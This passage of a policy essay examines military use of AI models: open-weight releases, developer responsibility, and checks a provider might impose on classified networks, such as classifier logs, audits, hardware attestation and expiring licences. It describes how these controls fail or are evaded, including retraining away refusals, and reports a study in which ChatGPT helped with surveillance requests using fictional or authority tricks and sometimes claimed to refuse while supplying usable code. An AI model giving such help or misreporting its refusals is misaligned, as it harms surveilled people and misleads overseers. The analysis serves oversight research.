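An army that has a good open-weight model can do without a provider that sets limits. Suppose the provider in the example licence refuses the fine-tuning in month 9 because of the unlawful strikes. The ministry could download another model, and the integrator's engineers could train it on the same targeting data. The ministry would lose some time and perhaps some quality, but nobody outside the project would have to approve the fine-tuning.

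The loss of quality is getting smaller. The House committees no longer think it safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind the American frontier in areas such as cybersecurity. Being a few months behind may matter in a fast-moving war, but an army that mainly needs to translate and sort intercepted messages may not need the best model.

Open weights could also appeal to the Pentagon after its dispute with Anthropic, because no supplier can switch off model weights it has downloaded and tested, or replace them with a more restrictive version. *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, has called for American open models. His stated reason was dependence on China, whose open models he said process more than 60% of the AI tokens used in the United States. That figure is hard to check because companies can run these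 models on private servers, where outsiders cannot count the tokens.

An army that uses a model with open weights does not have to worry about future updates, but it still has to trust whoever trained the version it downloaded. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The Pentagon has a similar fear that Anthropic might hide something in the next version of Claude.

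### Responsibility for the decision to release

Some people argue that a developer's responsibility ends when it publishes the weights, because it no longer controls the model. The law of complicity gives this argument considerable support. The developer gives everyone the same file and usually knows nothing about a particular army's plans, so its position is like Twitter's in the Taamneh case. It would be unreasonable to hold Meta responsible for everything that millions of strangers do with Llama.

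The argument is weaker under the UN Guiding Principles. They define business relationships to include state bodies directly linked to a company's products, which could cover an army that never contacted the developer. The OECD advises companies to do more before a sale when monitoring afterwards will be difficult, and this advice also applies to publishing a model's weights. The developer chose to give up control and could foresee the result. By the time Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it had already seen that a restricted licence did little to contain the first Llama.

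The developer's duty is better understood as applying earlier, when it decides whether to release the weights. An arms exporter can assess each buyer, but a developer that publishes weights makes them available to everyone, including buyers it would turn away. Before release, it should therefore test what a hostile army could do with the model after removing its refusals and fine-tuning it on military data.

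Developers may be testing models for the wrong risks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that a policy focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from surveillance and targeting, which armies already use AI for. It adds that no reliable method exists to stop widely available commercial models from contributing to this work. A model could pass every test for help with bioweapons and still be very good at identifying people from intercepted calls.

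Developers can judge a release by how much it adds to what armies can already download. This test is more workable than withholding any model that might help an army, which would rule out nearly every release because armies also need translation and computer code. However, each developer can compare its model with a rival's slightly older one, so a series of releases that each look harmless can greatly increase the risk. The developer that first publishes a dangerous ability should therefore meet a higher standard.

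In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's recent model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu published the weights anyway. It could have first offered the model only as a hosted service, which would have let it watch how people used the model and given software makers time to fix the flaws the model could find.

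Keeping weights private does not fully prevent military use either. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But those companies run their models as services, so they have a chance to notice and close suspicious accounts.

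Releasing weights openly also has benefits that a developer should weigh. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Meta plans to keep releasing open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that people may lose control and privacy if a few companies hold all the powerful AI. Published weights could also help victims of an unlawful strike, because investigators who knew which model an army had used could run it themselves and look for errors. They would learn much less, though, without the army's fine-tuned version and data.

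A developer that was careful in deciding to release a model is still responsible for what it later does for an army. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu's engineers did help the unit adapt a model, the company could no longer say that it had only published the weights.

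## Ways to check use on networks the provider cannot see

A provider that delivers a model to a classified network can negotiate checks before it signs the contract, unlike a developer that has published its weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that company red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them. The table compares six possible checks.

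| Check | What breach it could reveal | Who holds the evidence | Who can act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier logs with an agreed reviewer | Forbidden requests that are recognisable from their wording | The customer | The customer and, if the reviewer may report to it, the provider | Risk scoring exists; the agreed reviewer is a proposal |
| Cleared provider staff | Forbidden uses that staff see or hear about | The staff, under secrecy rules | The customer; the provider only if staff may tell it | OpenAI has agreed to supply such staff |
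| Audit by an inspector general, a legislature or a cleared third party | Misuse that appears in operational records | The government | The government and the legislature | Inspectors general exist; audit duties specific to AI are mostly proposals |
| Hardware or cryptographic proof | A swapped model or a disabled safeguard | The customer, which passes on a signed statement | Whoever receives the statement | Parts exist; the full system is a proposal |
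| Access that expires | None | Nobody | The provider, by not renewing | Time-limited contracts exist; a lock in the chip is a proposal |
| Training the model to refuse | None, unless somebody logs the refusals | The customer, if it keeps a log | Nobody has to, if the refusal works | In use |

### Controls that need the customer's cooperation

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 controls for governing AI models while they run, from metering requests to cutting off a customer. The ratings draw on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, which is encouraging for a provider that hosts its own model.

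Ansari also rated each control against different opponents. Against a state that runs the model on its own computers, Ansari rated 17 of the 20 inadequate and none fully adequate. Filters, usage meters and remote shutdown fail mainly because the state controls the machines. The other three gave partial protection: limits on the number of requests, cryptographic signatures on a model's instructions to other software, and proof, from a sealed part of a chip, that a particular model is running. Ansari rated request limits partly adequate on the assumption that the state still needs the provider's platform to operate at commercial scale. That assumption does not hold for a classified network with its own copy of the model, so request limits would not help there.

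These ratings are judgements, not test results. A second person re-rated seven of the controls for readiness and agreed exactly on five. Many more of the controls are useful when a defence ministry wants to keep to its contract, because they can expose an officer who breaks the ministry's own rules. They are much less likely to expose a ministry that has decided to hide a breach.

### Classifier logs and an agreed reviewer

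Under one proposal, the customer runs a classifier that scores every prompt, keeps the log on its own network, and lets a reviewer both sides accept read the alerts. The reviewer tells the provider only whether there was a breach, so no prompt has to leave the network. Part of this system already existed for Claude, in a monitor whose risk scores Anthropic could not read.

The reviewer would have many alerts to check. Suppose soldiers and analysts send a million prompts a day, and 10 of them break the policy. The classifier catches nine of these, misses one, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 1,009 alerts, of which only nine are real. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

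Catching every forbidden prompt would add only one real alert a day. Reducing false alarms matters more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of permitted prompts, it would raise about 109 alerts a day, and one in 12 would be real. A unit that lawfully selects targets all day would probably set off far more false alarms than a payroll office, so reviewers might get used to dismissing alerts from the unit where a real breach would do the most harm.

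A log is much more useful after a specific allegation. Suppose the unit in the example licence's UN report sends 500 prompts a day and the unlawful strikes took place over three weeks. The reviewer then has 10,500 prompts to examine, with perhaps ten false alarms, and can search them for the names of the places that were hit.

A military contract should require the customer to keep its logs for years, so that they are still available when UN investigators publish their findings. That may happen long after the usual retention periods end. According to the documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days.

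The customer could also edit the log. To guard against this, the customer could send the reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the prompts, but it no longer matches the file if anyone changes the file afterwards. This would not detect prompts that the customer never logged.

### Cleared staff from the provider

People who work alongside the users can learn things that a classifier would miss, such as what an answer was for. But these employees, like the cleared staff that OpenAI has promised, may not be allowed to tell the company everything they learn.

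A former Google DeepMind researcher has suggested a partial solution in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposed set of rules for AI companies. A seven-person body inside the company would check government contracts against two standards: human control over each use of force, and no AI profiling of people who are not already under investigation. Two or three members would have top secret clearance and might be unable to explain a finding to their colleagues. An employee on the project could still ask for its status and get a short answer, such as that the company's leaders had overridden a finding of non-compliance. The proposal treats these answers as unclassified, though the government would have to agree.

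The proposal would also let the company suspend a customer within 72 hours of having a reasonable basis to believe there had been a violation. If the customer obstructed monitoring, the company would suspend the service within 15 days.

These powers require a live connection. The company would therefore supply AI for targeting or surveillance only from its own cloud or on customer machines that stay connected to it. It would supply isolated networks with only narrow models for tasks such as translation, after removing other abilities as far as possible. The provider in the example licence could not have sold the ministry a general-purpose model on those terms.

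This is probably the strictest of the proposals, and it would be hard to get customers to accept it while rivals deliver general-purpose models without such conditions. Its author expected the Pentagon to want no terms. A US provider that kept the power to suspend use might also risk exclusion under the D.C. Circuit's reading of supply-chain law.

The review body's records would be legally privileged, and the company could choose which ones to show a court. Privilege may help the body's members speak frankly, but the family of someone killed in a strike could not obtain the records without the company's consent.

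### Audits by government and cleared outsiders

An auditor with full access can compare prompts with orders, strike records and legal advice. The Pentagon's inspector general can already audit classified programmes. The defence secretary can stop an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. An inspector general can report misuse and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but cannot order a unit to stop using a model.

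Auditors also depend on the military to keep the right records. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that is not yet law, would require such records before deployment. Before the Pentagon could use an AI system for high-risk work such as recommending targets, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system's logs were good enough for an investigation. The Pentagon would also have to document the system's intended missions and known flaws.

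The Pentagon would normally give the House and Senate armed services committees 15 days' notice before putting a new category of high-risk AI into operation. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. The notice would have to describe the mission and name the people accountable for decisions. Congress could then compare the notice with later use.

The bill would give the provider no right to any of this information. It would instead require companies that supply frontier models to report stolen weights or tampering to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The list of reportable incidents does not expressly include a forbidden use by the Pentagon. But the bill would write limits similar to Anthropic's two red lines into law, by restricting domestic AI profiling of Americans and banning most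 autonomous weapons. Violations would then be a matter for Congress and the courts as well as for a supplier with a contract.

Congress has already required a narrower review. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to report by August 31 on how it secures its AI systems, including commercial tools that protect them while they run, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Such tools might produce useful logs, but the review does not cover what soldiers do with the systems.

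An American inspector general has no authority over the foreign ministry in the example licence. The provider would have to rely on the ministry's own auditors or negotiate for a cleared third party, perhaps a retired judge. Under the DeepMind researcher's proposal, the company and the government would choose a neutral auditor of this kind together. Where a contract allows any lawful use, the company would also insist on seeing the legal opinions behind the intended uses. These could reveal a doubtful reading of the law before anyone acted on it.

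### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Some chips can seal off a computation and sign a statement of which software is running inside. If the customer replaced the provider's model with a retrained copy, or switched off its filter, the chip would no longer produce the expected statement. Nvidia documents these features for its H100 and B200 chips, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered such signed statements to customers who send prompts to their models. Ansari estimated that this could change within two to three years.

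*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger check, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. That processor would issue signed receipts for the chip's work and combine them into a short claim, for example that every request in March went to the approved model with its filter on. The receipts would have to account for all the chips' computing capacity, so unlogged work would leave a gap, which could reveal prompts missing from a classifier log.

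The provider could also encrypt the weights so that only the ministry's registered chips could run them. Extra copies would then be useless on any other chip, so it would matter much less that nobody can count them.

Checking compliance would require very little information to leave the network. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a military data centre could be fully isolated and release only brief statements that it had complied.

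Nobody has built the full system, and its designers say that good physical security and verification methods could take several years. The proof would also cover only the chips that have the equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is a draft plan for checking rival states' AI by adding equipment to existing data centres. It leaves aside data centres that inspectors do not know about. In a reply to a reader, its author conceded that this problem was very important and more political than technical.

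Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that could show that a given model produced a given answer without revealing the prompt or the weights. Researchers have demonstrated this on small models. For the largest models, according to Ansari, the extra computing required is orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable.

Political agreement may be harder to get than the technology. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal for states to let each other inspect an agreed selection of weights, code, training data and logs. It also notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without a working verification system. If governments are this reluctant to accept inspection from one another, a company has little leverage to inspect its own customer.

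### Access that expires unless the provider renews it

A provider cannot reliably send a shutdown signal to a network it does not control, because the customer can block it. Petrie and colleagues instead propose a chip that stops working unless it receives a fresh signed licence. The provider could then end access by not renewing the licence. They consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

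An expiry date makes the provider reconsider the customer at regular intervals, although it does not reveal a breach. With three-month licences, the provider in the example would have faced a renewal in month 6, when the UN report appeared, and could have asked the customer to explain the strikes before signing again.

The DeepMind researcher proposes 12-month licences for isolated networks. An expiry date in a contract is much weaker than a lock in the chip, because the installed copy of the model would keep working after the licence ran out unless something technical stopped it.

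### Refusals and the study of ChatGPT

Training a model to refuse works even on an isolated network, because the behavior is stored in the model's weights. But a customer may be able to retrain the model to remove the refusals, or may ask the provider for fewer of them, as the Pentagon asked OpenAI.

Refusals may also be unreliable for surveillance requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports the results of 110 such requests made to the public version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, each in a new session without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written as plain instructions, and with 40 of the 55 that used tricks such as a fictional story or a claim of official authority. The two sets contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure how well the tricks work.

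ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, answering 11 of 12. It also helped with 12 of 15 requests about physical infrastructure such as camera networks. In four cases it said it was refusing but supplied usable code, and two automated classifiers gave all four answers low scores for harm. Counting the refusals in a log would therefore understate how often the model helped.

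Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to find out what ChatGPT could produce, so the total of 73 out of 110 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps ordinary users. One person judged all the answers, though two AI models agreed with 84.5% to 95.5% of those judgements, depending on the model and its instructions. The study did not test any model built for a military.

Its most relevant finding for a provider is that neutral technical wording hid the purpose of a request. ChatGPT treated a request to design a facial recognition system for 500 cameras as ordinary engineering and answered it.

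### Why a prompt often does not show the end use

An officer might give a model the movement records of 300 trucks and ask it to rank the trucks by how often they visit a certain depot. A supply officer might use the list to plan repairs, while a targeting officer might use it to choose which drivers to follow and kill. The two prompts could be identical, so even a perfect text classifier could not distinguish the two uses.

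Proof from hardware also has trouble showing what a model is used for. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for software flaws looks the same on a chip whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that it would be hard to tell from a drone's chip whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Proof that the approved model ran with its filter on is useful, but it does not show what the customer did with the output.

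Patterns across many prompts reveal more than a single prompt does. If an agency asks for 50,000 summaries of private messages, each about a different person, it is probably conducting mass surveillance, however innocent each request looks. A provider's ban on mass surveillance is therefore easier to monitor than a ban on helping with unlawful strikes, since a single strike may involve only a few ordinary prompts.

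A reviewer needs the customer's records to connect a prompt with its end use. The contract could require each request to include the number of the mission or case it serves, and require the military to record what officers did with the answer. After an unlawful strike, the reviewer could use these records to find the prompts behind it. An officer could enter a false number, but the reviewer could check it against the orders issued that day.

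### Secrecy, reliability in combat and dependence on a supplier

An enemy could learn from a log of prompts what commanders are worried about and whom they are watching, so armed forces have good reason to limit who can read it. They could keep the log on their own network, delay the review until an operation is over and release only the reviewer's conclusion. This would reduce the risk considerably, and the provider would not have to read any prompts.

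The need for reliability in combat is a stronger objection to blocking prompts than to monitoring them. A commentary from Fudan University notes that American contract wording reduces the risk of a supplier vetoing a mission in real time, but that the company's principles may then not be verifiable limits on classified networks. If the classifier in the calculation blocked prompts instead of flagging them, it would stop about 1,000 permitted requests a day, some of them perhaps from units under fire. Flagging the same requests for review the next morning would not interrupt them, so a military could reasonably accept monitoring even if it rejected blocking.

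Expiring access has a similar problem, because a missed renewal could shut down a system during a battle. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could fall back to a limited set of approved tasks instead of stopping. They also describe an arrangement in which the customer gets private access that the developer can never withdraw, and the developer gets a guarantee that nobody can remove the safeguards. That would suit a commander, but the provider could not cut off a ministry that used the model for a massacre. A provider has to choose between these designs before delivery.

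*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes the most detailed case against depending on a supplier. It argues that a supplier can influence military decisions by building restrictions into the model, changing it through updates or threatening to withdraw it. The military may also be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and its staff may gradually adapt their practice to what one product will do.

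Wei and Shu propose making the model replaceable. The state would own the software around it, which would choose a model for each task, set limits on use and require human approval before any serious action. All models would deliver their output in a common format so that the military could swap one for another. Wei and Shu also propose testing whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. They describe a concept and report no experiment, and swapping models may be harder than it sounds if staff have built their work around how one model behaves.

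This design would weaken a provider's bargaining position, because a military that can easily change models has less reason to accept a provider's red lines. But it would also require the state to log the prompts, model version, human interventions and outcome of each action, which a reviewer would need to trace a strike back to a prompt. A provider that cannot keep control of its model could still make it a condition of sale that an independent reviewer can read the log.
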